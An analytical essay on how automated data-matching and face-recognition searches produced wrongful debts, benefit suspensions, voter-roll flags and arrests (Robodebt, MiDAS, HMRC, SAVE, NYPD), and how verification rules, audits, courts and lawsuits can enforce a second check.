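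Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports no earnings for those months. The tax office's figure of A$26,000 for the year is also correct. But averaged over 26 fortnights it comes to A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The table uses a simplified income test, in which the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

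| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit the averaged figure would allow | None | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

She would get a bill for A$5,850 covering 13 fortnights, though she owed nothing. A second official working independently from the same tax record would calculate the same bill. Checking her payslips or calling her employer to ask when she left would reveal the mistake at once.

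Income averaging works for people whose pay never changes, but they seldom need benefits for part of a year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford notes that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers could follow up a discrepancy by asking the employer for payroll records. Under the new scheme, the department wrote to the recipient with the annual figure and asked her to confirm or correct it. If she didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips that might be six years old, the department could use the average, so she had to disprove a debt that nobody had established. As with Horizon, someone else often held the records that would have cleared her, but here the department had legal powers to get them from the employer.

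By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Tribunal members also rejected income averaging in numerous appeals (Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The government still carried on until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*).

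A Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called income averaging "without other evidence" a "patently unreliable methodology". The commission found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

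The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making. The government consulted on a general legal framework for automated decisions in late 2024 and early 2025. From December 10, 2026, a narrower duty under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. A benefit recipient could learn from such a policy that a program calculates debts, but the duty doesn't require anyone to check her debt before sending the bill.

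### MiDAS

Michigan made much the same mistake with quarterly figures instead of annual ones. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare claimants' records with employers' and identify possible fraud. The system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

American employers generally report wages by the quarter, while unemployed people claim benefits by the week. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. If the state averages his wages over all 13 weeks, he seems to have earned $500 a week while claiming. The state could then demand the benefits back and add a penalty of four times that sum.

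Lawyers for the unemployed noticed a surge in appeals, and in August 2015 the agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases by itself. The agency later reviewed the old findings in two groups. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the counts for the first group, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the second.

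| | Decided by the system alone | Identified by the system, with some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings overturned | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share overturned | 93% | 47.5% |

The second column is an interim count from May 2017, when the agency was about halfway through some 28,000 cases. The first column is also open to dispute. A document on the Maryland General Assembly's website gives an error rate of 85% across 40,195 fully automated cases, though the great majority were wrong by either count.

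Findings with staff involvement were wrong about half as often as those without it. This is some evidence for human review, but not strong evidence, because the cases weren't assigned at random and staff may have handled the ones with better evidence. The agency's list of reasons for reversals helps explain why staff still got nearly half of their cases wrong. In 72% of the reversals (about 4,950 cases, or a third of all those reviewed), the original finding depended on wages averaged over a quarter. Staff had the same quarterly totals as the computer and accepted the same bad inference from them. All other reasons combined led to reversals in only about 13% of the cases reviewed.

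Some of the claimants whose cases were reversed may really have been working. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency dropped these cases unless it could get week-by-week wages from an employer, which was often difficult.

The number of people wrongly accused is also uncertain. A University of Michigan (2024) explainer puts it at about 40,000, but the agency gives roughly that figure for everyone with a fraud finding in the period, including people whose findings it later upheld. The lawsuit was settled for $20 million in 2024, nearly nine years after it began.

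Michigan now has trained staff make every fraud finding. The ban on averaging has probably protected more people than that change, because staff had been averaging too.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), tested a good separate check and then dropped it. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the United Kingdom. To find parents who had moved abroad, it had the Home Office match claimants against airline data and return the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

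According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC's travel data come mainly from details that airlines submit before departure. A family that cancels its holiday at the last minute can therefore appear to have left the country, and one that flies to France and returns by ferry can appear never to have come back.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff first checked the matches against Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax, because a parent still earning a British wage had probably not emigrated. This check removed 527 of 4,183 matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC investigated the remaining 3,656 claimants and found that 61% were ineligible.

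Payroll records are fairly independent of travel records, because a canceled flight doesn't change what an employer reports. But they can't settle every case. A company director can live in Spain and draw a British salary, and The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* notes that the payroll check doesn't cover people who are self-employed or on benefits.

HMRC expanded the program in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available, so it brought in temporary workers. It decided the PAYE check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Tomlinson (2025), a Treasury minister, told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that the purpose was "to streamline the process". The travel data also covered five years instead of the pilot's 12 months, which HMRC noticed only later. As a result, it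 investigated some parents over absences that had ended before their child was born.

By October HMRC had suspended 23,794 payments. It told the auditors that it hadn't used automated decision-making, because its staff took the decisions to suspend. A rule that only required a human decision would therefore have been satisfied. These were the results by April 2026:

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
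| Cleared by payroll records | 5,327 | 22% |
| Confirmed as eligible in another way | 8,829 | 37% |
| Found ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Still undecided | 628 | 3% |

HMRC cleared the 5,327 by mid-November, within about two weeks of bringing back a simplified PAYE check. The new staff did the work after some training, which suggests that HMRC could have trained them before suspending anyone.

In a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), put the latest totals at about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible. Northern Ireland had the worst results: 744 of 826 families (90%) turned out to be eligible. Many people there fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across a border with no passport checks.

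The errors were discovered because parents phoned. Newspapers and members of Parliament took up the issue in October, and HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of the month. It apologized, restored payments and let people confirm by phone that they still lived in the country. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. The committee's chair called dropping the checks a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

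When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it went back to doing the PAYE check first and added sea and rail journeys to the travel data. It also excluded people in Northern Ireland who had traveled to Ireland. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it ends the claim. Almost half of the roughly 650 new cases HMRC had closed by late July were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. That share may well rise, because ineligible cases took longer to close in the first rollout.

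### Voter rolls and the SAVE system

HMRC could backdate a payment it had wrongly stopped, but a voter who misses an election because of an error can't vote in it later. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security rebuilt SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which officials had mostly used to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. The new version drew on Social Security records and let states check their entire voter rolls for noncitizens.

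Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their Social Security records may never show their new status. If the record lists someone as a noncitizen, SAVE searches other federal databases, but it can't always find the right person in them. An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that SAVE had made persistent mistakes about people born abroad, some of whom had since become citizens.

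Texas checked more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens. In October 2025 it sent the names to the counties to investigate. Neither the state nor most counties first checked the names with the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), which issues driver's licenses and keeps copies of the passports and other documents applicants present. Officials who did consult another record often found that the flagged voters were citizens.

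| Place | People flagged | What officials found |
|---|---|---|
| Potter County, Texas | 9 | 3 had proof of citizenship on file with DPS |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 had already proved their citizenship to DPS |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half were citizens |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 remained on a revised list |

The Missouri lists shrank as the federal government corrected its results, partly by adding passport data. But local clerks had already seen that the lists were wrong. The second form that Boone County's clerk, Brianna Lennon, pulled from her files had been initialed by a member of her staff who had registered the man at his naturalization ceremony. Other clerks recognized neighbors and colleagues. This is good evidence for having the responsible official check the matches, at least when she has her own files and knows the people in them. Yet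 Missouri had told clerks to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results.

Homeland Security claimed to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia, but most of them had only applied to register, and their applications were still pending (Groves, 2026, *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*).

Texas did not ask DPS to check its whole list until May 2026, and it received the results about six weeks later. It then told counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship the records confirmed, without waiting for the voters to act (The Texas Tribune). By September, the state had confirmed that nearly 600 of the flagged people were citizens and had referred 117 others for investigation (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*).

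DPS records are better evidence that someone is a citizen than that someone isn't. A woman who showed a green card for her license in 2015 and became a citizen in 2020 may look like a noncitizen in both the DPS and SAVE databases if neither has recorded her naturalization. The state's elections director said that most of the SAVE results were consistent with DPS data, but this is weaker support for SAVE than it sounds.

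The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found a similar error rate in a national study. SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked as potential noncitizens, and at least 22% of those flagged were citizens (Stella 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). The center still considers SAVE useful for confirming citizenship but says officials need to vet its noncitizen results against other information.

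The courts have intervened too, mainly over privacy and voting rights. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the overhaul of SAVE, but another judge ordered Homeland Security to restore four states' access under an earlier settlement. Neither ruling prevents Texas from continuing to investigate the people it has already flagged.

### Scale, savings and who does the checking

The agencies' best argument for data matching is scale. Without it, HMRC would have had to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time, bothering millions of people to find a few thousand who had left. Data matching let it contact fewer than 1% of them. HMRC also estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, and it had expected the whole program to return about £14 for each pound spent. Michigan's officials likewise defended MiDAS in 2015 as saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan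 Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015).

Data matching is useful, but that doesn't justify skipping a second check of the matches. Texas took about six weeks to compare 2,724 names with its own license records, and HMRC took about two weeks to clear more than 5,000 families. Neither had to write to anyone. A separate check can be much harder when someone outside the agency holds the second record, as Michigan found when it asked employers for weekly wages. Even then, the Michigan agency could have taken no action in the cases it couldn't prove.

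Supporters of SAVE also point to its accuracy. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project told The Washington Times (2026) that 98% was pretty good for a government program. SAVE did far better than that across Texas's roll of 18 million voters, where it is known to have wrongly flagged nearly 600 citizens, or about one voter in 30,000. But those citizens make up 22% of the people it flagged. Because noncitizens on the rolls are so rare, even a tiny error rate produces a large share of wrong flags, and an official with a list of flags needs to know that share.

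Another defense is that someone else checks the results. Brian Broderick, who runs the federal division responsible for SAVE, said it was up to the states to decide what to do with its results. The Texas secretary of state's office said it hadn't reviewed them because it isn't an investigative agency. It passed them to the counties. Many counties were unsure how to investigate and wrote to the voters, so people whose federal records were wrong were left to do the checking themselves.

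### Does asking the person count as verification?

Most of these agencies could say they gave people a right to reply, in some cases before acting. Texas voters got a letter and 30 days to prove their citizenship, and those who lost their registration could restore it immediately by bringing proof, even to a polling place (KERA News, 2025). When Alaska removed 3,048 people from its rolls as possible noncitizens, its elections director said that contacting her office to confirm their citizenship was "not an onerous request" and required no paperwork, according to News From The States.

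Asking the claimant can produce evidence. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement came from information that the agency got by contacting the claimant. She may be the only person who knows that she worked for six weeks and not thirteen, or that she missed her flight. A payslip is separate evidence because it comes from her employer, but her word alone is weaker, since someone who had moved to Spain and wanted to keep the money would also say that she still lived in Leeds. The National Audit Office thinks HMRC's telephone confirmations probably lowered the standard of proof, so some of the families HMRC cleared may not have been eligible.

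Failure to reply is more of a problem, because HMRC ended the claims of people who didn't respond. In January 2026 it still had about 5,600 open cases, and Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports Marks as saying that these people had not responded and "were deemed to have left the country". Over the next month HMRC closed about 5,200 cases and counted about 4,600 of them as ineligible. It therefore probably decided about half of the 9,300 cases in its final count, and perhaps more, on the basis that people hadn't replied. The number of ineligible families has fallen by about 300 since February, as some of them asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

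Failure to reply is some evidence that a family has emigrated, because it won't be at its old address to open the letter. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of families that have left fail to reply, compared with 20% of those still in Britain. Silence is then 4.5 times as likely from a family that has left, and it raises the probability that the family has gone from 50% to about 82%. That would justify a closer look, but nearly one in five of the silent families would still be entitled to the money. A 14-page form with 73 questions, which HMRC sent to people who had traveled to much of Europe, would have put off more of the families still in Britain.

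A missing reply is weaker evidence of a voter's citizenship status than a reply. Noncitizens may not answer the letter because they are afraid, but citizens may not answer either, because they have moved or think it is a scam. Suppose half the people on a list are noncitizens, and 70% of the noncitizens and 40% of the citizens don't answer. A missing reply then raises the probability that someone is a noncitizen only from 50% to 64%.

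In Michigan, a person's failure to answer a MiDAS questionnaire could be almost useless as evidence of fraud. MiDAS sent the questionnaires to an online mailbox on the benefits website, which people may have had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to reply, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). A letter charging them with fraud followed, and after a 30-day appeal period the state started taking money from their wages and tax refunds. If honest and dishonest people are equally unlikely to see a question, their failure to answer it doesn't help tell them apart. Those who did see a notice may not have known how to respond. State auditors found in 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016)).

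In Denton County, Texas, SAVE flagged 84 voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on registration forms already in the county's files that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them by mistake. Nobody had established the status of the other 58. The county's elections administrator, Frank Phillips, removed those who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, though he suspected that most people on the list were citizens.

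Asking someone is a good way to get evidence, but officials can't treat a failure to answer as evidence, and the 1988 computer-matching law requires verification as well as notice. Celia Israel, the voter registrar in Travis County, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that officials should use the records they have "before we ask a voter to demonstrate citizenship". Checking records first spares most of the people whom a record can clear from having to prove their citizenship, and leaves officials with fewer letters to follow up.

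HMRC's new process puts the steps in the right order, but it still ends a claim if the parent misses two deadlines. If a family hasn't replied, an official could ask the school whether the children still attend. HMRC used to make parents get a letter from the school, and a parent who never saw the request could not have sent one.

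## Are written verification rules followed and enforced?

Police who wrongly arrested someone after a face search often had a written rule that should have prevented the arrest. In January 2019, a man accused of stealing from a hotel gift shop in Woodbridge, New Jersey, gave officers a fake driver's license and fled. A face search of the license photo returned Nijeer Parks as a match, and the report came with a warning that the match was only a lead. The police obtained a warrant anyway, and Parks spent about ten days in jail, although he had been about 30 miles away during the theft.

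Detroit had a similar rule when its police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023. They held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the charges a month later. The search had returned a 2015 booking photograph of her, which the police used in a lineup even though the state had a newer picture on her driver's license. The detective could argue that she had followed the rule because she held a lineup.

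Officers can break a verification rule by skipping a required step, or satisfy it with a step that adds almost nothing. Auditors can find skipped steps by looking for missing signatures, but they have to read the case files to judge whether a completed step was useful.

In January 2025 the Washington Post published a review of 23 police departments that had detailed records of their face searches. Fifteen of them had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, usually in breach of their own policies. Because the review counts departments, it doesn't show how common such arrests are. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same failure in Florida, where police treated the candidates from a search as probable cause.

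Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police have repeatedly shown they can't be trusted with face recognition. That may be right, but many of these departments had little more than a warning on a form, so their failures are weaker evidence against enforced rules.

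### New York's rule on paper

The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy updated in February, is much more detailed. A detective who wants a search has to send the picture and a case number to a specially trained investigator. The investigator searches a gallery of arrest and parole photographs and compares the candidates with the picture by eye, looking at features such as the ears, hairline and scars. If one seems to match, other trained investigators review it, and a supervisor decides whether to approve it. The detective gets a report naming a possible match only after that approval.

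The report carries a notice that the match alone does not establish probable cause. The detective must find "other corroborating evidence" before making an arrest. Three senior officials must approve any search of photographs outside the department's own gallery, and they need a specific reason to allow it in each case.

This is at least as strict as Indiana's procedure, and it makes peer review a standard step instead of something analysts "should" do. But the reviewers aren't required to work blind. If they disagree, the supervisor tells staff to keep investigating, so one reviewer's doubts don't necessarily clear the candidate.

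The policy is also much more specific about reviewing the match than about corroborating it. Several people have to compare the two faces, but the detective, who has the strongest interest in an arrest, is responsible for finding other evidence. Unlike Detroit's policy, New York's does not list what evidence is acceptable, so a detective could follow every step for reviewing the match and then rely on a lineup for corroboration.

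Employees who misuse face recognition are subject to administrative penalties and possibly criminal ones, but it is unclear whether an overworked supervisor who skips a review has misused it.

### What the city's inspector found

At a city council hearing in February 2025, Council Member Tiffany Cabán pressed Deputy Commissioner Gerber on whether officers had ever broken the rules on surveillance technology. He acknowledged that they had not always followed department policies perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025).

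That August the Legal Aid Society, the city's largest group of public defenders, asked the police department's inspector general to investigate, in *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). The inspector general works for the city's Department of Investigation, not for the police. The police department said it does not use face recognition to establish probable cause, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition* (2025).

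The inspector general's report, released on November 17, 2026, found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. It also found that the police largely comply with the city's surveillance law, the POST Act. Both findings can be true because the Act requires the department to publish policies on how it uses surveillance technology. A department can satisfy the Act by publishing a good policy and then fail to follow it.

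CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, relays some of the report's figures from an article in Biometric Update. In 2025 the department's main face-search unit, the Facial Identification Section, ran about 26,000 analyses. That year a different unit got approval to ask Customs and Border Protection for nearly 100 searches of photographs from outside the department's gallery. The Intelligence Division runs its own searches, and about a third of them lacked the supervisor's review that the policy requires.

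That third covers only the Intelligence Division's searches, so applying it to the main unit's 26,000 would give the wrong number of skipped reviews.

The missing reviews are still worrying because they occurred in a unit of the Intelligence Division that, according to the Legal Aid Society, runs searches after the main unit has failed to find a match. A first search may fail because the picture is poor or because the culprit isn't in the gallery. Either problem makes a wrong candidate more likely in the second search, so these searches probably need careful review more than most.

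Supervisors may have done some of the reviews without recording them, since the inspector also found gaps in record keeping. But without a record, a supervisor can't show what she thought of a match, and if the match turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell whether she missed the error or never reviewed it.

A police spokesperson told The Chief that the department was reviewing the report. Legal Aid said it confirmed the group's concerns.

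### The arrest of Trevis Williams

Counting missing signatures can overlook problems like the one in a case from Legal Aid's letter. In early 2025, a man exposed himself to a woman near Union Square in Manhattan. Two months later, after a face search, police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. According to ABC7 New York's *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*, Williams says the only similarities were that both were Black men with locks.

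Williams's phone showed that he had been miles from the scene, driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn. He spent two days in jail. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case after her office said it had evidence of where he was, though they eventually dropped the case. Williams said he still thinks about what would have happened if he'd had to register as a sex offender.

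The police had more than the match, because the woman had also picked Williams from a photo lineup. His arrest is therefore consistent with the NYPD's policy statement that it has never arrested anyone "solely based on facial recognition results." But her choice was weak corroboration, for the reasons that apply to any lineup after a face search. Her description of the man's height and weight was better evidence, because it came from her memory before the software had suggested anyone, and it didn't fit Williams.

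A second or third face examiner might not have helped, because examiners compare faces, and a photograph cropped to the face doesn't show that a man is six feet two. The detective could have checked his height in the booking record that usually accompanies an arrest photograph. If every required reviewer had approved the match, an audit that only counted approvals would have recorded the search as compliant.

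In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported related problems with retrospective face searches, which use recorded images. It found that some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence, not evidence, and that some cases had too little corroboration. Training can fix the first problem fairly easily, but the second will persist even among well-trained officers unless someone defines what corroboration they need to find.

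The Home Office announced a statutory framework for police face recognition on November 4, 2026. A statute could turn a force's internal policy into a legal duty, which would make breaches harder to ignore. But a duty merely to "corroborate" a match would let officers count their own opinion of the photographs, or a witness's choice from a lineup, as corroboration. To prevent an arrest like Williams's, the framework would have to exclude both, or at least require other evidence.

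### Who can enforce a rule

Several people can discover that an officer has broken a verification rule, but most of them can do so only after the arrest.

| Means of enforcement | What it can reveal | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's approval | A poor match or missing corroboration | A supervisor who is willing to refuse | Before the arrest |
| Search log | Searches without a recorded review | Someone who reads the log | Before or after |
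| Disclosure to a judge | A case that rests on the match | The detective, then the judge | Before, if police seek a warrant |
| Disclosure to the defendant | A false match, or evidence the police ignored | The prosecutor, then the defense lawyer | After |
| Exclusion of evidence | A breach that produced evidence for the trial | The defense lawyer, then the judge | After |
| Damages suit | An arrest without probable cause | The person arrested | After, often by years |
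| Outside audit | Reviews that a department skips routinely | The auditor, then the department or lawmakers | Usually after |

Supervisors can stop an arrest by withholding approval, but they often approve nearly everything. In the first half of 2025, New York police supervisors judged 99% of the street stops they reviewed to be compliant, while the department's own audit section and a court-appointed monitor both found substantial noncompliance. These findings concern street stops rather than face searches, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same department's supervisors to be much tougher on a face match.

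Software that hides the candidate's name until a supervisor approves the match would prevent skipped reviews at little cost, but it wouldn't make anyone review the match carefully.

A log allows someone else to check the supervisor. Because New York requires a case number, an auditor could follow a search from the picture to the arrest and see what evidence the detective gathered in between. But a department can log only the searches it knows about. Fargo's police arrested Angela Lipps after a search by a neighboring department, and in the Jacksonville Beach case a sergeant from another agency apparently ran the search. Kimberlee Williams's name came from somebody on an email list. In all three cases, the arresting department could have kept a perfect log that contained no record of the search.

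To close this gap, a rule has to apply to any match an officer uses, whoever ran the search. The officer would have to record who ran the search, which picture they used, and whether anyone reviewed the result. In Fargo, recording which picture West Fargo had searched might have revealed that it was the picture on the fake ID.

### Judges and defense lawyers

A judge can refuse a warrant, so telling her about the match gives her a chance to prevent a wrongful arrest. But knowing that the police used face recognition is not enough. The Fargo documents disclosed its use but gave the impression that the software had recognized Lipps in the bank's video. A useful warrant application would state which picture the police searched, whether the search returned other candidates, what evidence remains without the match, and what evidence points the other way, such as the eight-inch height difference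 in Trevis Williams's case.

But the detective writes the application, and the judge usually hears from nobody else. US law lets a defendant challenge a warrant if an officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge and there would have been no probable cause without the misleading part. This gives detectives some reason to be honest, but the challenge comes after the arrest. Police can also arrest someone for a serious crime without a warrant if they have probable cause, and then a judge reviews the arrest only afterward.

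Defense lawyers have a stronger reason than anyone else to find a mistake. The NYPD gives information from a face search to the prosecutor, who passes it to the defendant under the state's disclosure laws. A lawyer who learns of the search can ask for the candidate list and the examiner's notes, and can look for evidence the police never sought, as Lipps's lawyer did with Lipps's bank records.

Disclosure may come too late to help someone who has already lost a job or a home, and it depends on the prosecutor knowing about the search. If a detective's file says only that a witness picked the suspect from a lineup, neither the prosecutor nor the defense lawyer has any reason to ask how the suspect came to be in it. Requiring officers to record every match they use would therefore also make disclosure work better.

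### Excluding evidence

A court can penalize the prosecution by excluding evidence that police obtained by breaking a rule. Maryland does this for some breaches of its face-search law, such as using a match that no trained person has verified. Prosecutors there already can't introduce the match itself at trial, so they risk losing the evidence it led to, such as stolen goods found in the suspect's apartment.

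This gives prosecutors a strong reason to ask detectives about reviews before a case reaches court. It does much less for someone wrongly arrested. Prosecutors dropped the cases against Parks, Woodruff and Trevis Williams before any trial at which a judge could have excluded evidence. A guilty person may benefit more, because the police are more likely to have found evidence against him that he wants excluded.

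Excluding evidence is meant to change how police behave in later cases. This is a fair defense of exclusion where police expect a trial, but many criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and a defendant who accepts a deal in the first week may never learn that a reviewer skipped a step.

### Damages suits

Someone like Parks can sue. Robert Williams's suit produced Detroit's present rules, which a federal court can enforce. But those rules came more than four years after his arrest, and few people have a national civil-rights organization to represent them, as Williams did.

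A plaintiff in an American federal suit also has to show more than a policy violation. The Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, while a department's verification rule may require more. An officer who ignores the department's corroboration rule can therefore win if a judge thinks the match and a lineup together amounted to probable cause.

Even when an officer lacked probable cause, qualified immunity protects her from paying damages unless she violated a right that earlier decisions had clearly established. The Ninth Circuit has said that Denise Green's case clearly established a limit on drawing guns because of an unconfirmed plate alert. There is far less case law on face matches. The Kentucky judge who let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit proceed wrote that an uncorroborated AI conclusion can't justify an arrest, but one trial judge's ruling generally doesn't settle the law for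 officers elsewhere. An appeals court would have to agree before plaintiffs in its region could rely on that rule.

The city has no such immunity, but a plaintiff usually has to prove that its policy, customs or poor training caused the violation. A written warning can help the city, because its lawyers can blame a detective for disobeying it. Evidence that supervisors routinely skip reviews would help the plaintiff rebut that argument, because it suggests that the written rule wasn't the department's real practice. An audit that documents skipped reviews can therefore strengthen a later lawsuit, even if the auditor can't punish anyone.

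### Audits without power

New York's inspector general can see many cases at once, including searches that led to no arrest and so gave nobody a reason to complain. That let it report a pattern in the Intelligence Division that no single defendant would have noticed.

The New York City police inspector general can only recommend changes. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police*, published by the city's Department of Investigation in April 2025, reported that the police had fully implemented 120 of 238 recommendations from the previous ten years. Some of the rest may have been partly implemented or unwise, so the figure doesn't show that the department ignored half of the recommendations. But the police can decline a recommendation, whereas Detroit must follow the terms of its settlement while the court's supervision lasts.

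The best arrangement would probably combine them. An auditor would examine a sample of cases every year, and someone with authority over the police would have to act on the results. For example, a city council could suspend a unit's access to face searches if more than 5% of the unit's matches lacked reviews, and restore access once a new sample passed. The police would then have a reason to fix the problem before anybody sued.

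### What a missing review does not tell an auditor

A skipped review is not a wrongful arrest. The candidate may have been the culprit, or the detective may have cleared him the next morning. A reviewer might also have approved a wrong match if she had looked at it. The number of additional wrong matches that reach detectives because of skipped reviews is

*N* × *e* × *s* × *c*

where *N* is the number of matches that examiners propose, *e* is the share of those that are wrong, *s* is the share for which the supervisor skips the review, and *c* is the share of wrong matches that she would have caught.

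Suppose examiners propose 900 matches and the supervisor skips a third of the reviews. The other figures below are invented.

| Wrong matches among those proposed | Wrong matches a supervisor would catch | Additional wrong matches sent to detectives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 12 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 40% | 1.2 |

An audit of signatures measures only *s*, which is one third in every row. The harm varies tenfold across the rows, depending on two numbers that nobody has published for New York. In the second row, the supervisors are so bad at catching mistakes that requiring them to do every review would hardly help, so the department should train or replace them first.

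The number of known wrongful arrests can't fill the gap. Legal Aid told The Chief that it had seen seven involving face recognition in five years. Dividing these by the number of searches would give a misleadingly low rate (roughly one in 19,000, if the department ran 26,000 searches in each of those years), because many searches produce no match and many matches lead to no arrest. The seven are also only the cases that one organization knows about. A man who pleaded guilty to avoid waiting in jail would not be among them, and his case would look like a success in the department's records.

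HMRC could count its mistakes much more easily than police can. After it wrongly stopped child benefit payments, it reviewed almost all of the suspended claims and recorded which families were eligible. Police could similarly review a random sample of arrests that followed face matches. If investigators reexamined 300 and found that none was wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such arrests were wrong.

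Investigators would have to recognize a wrongful arrest, which gets harder with time. Shops record over their security video and phone companies delete location records, so a case from three years ago may contain little except the match and the lineup. Investigators would do better to examine arrests within a few weeks, while a time card or a bank record can still show where someone was.
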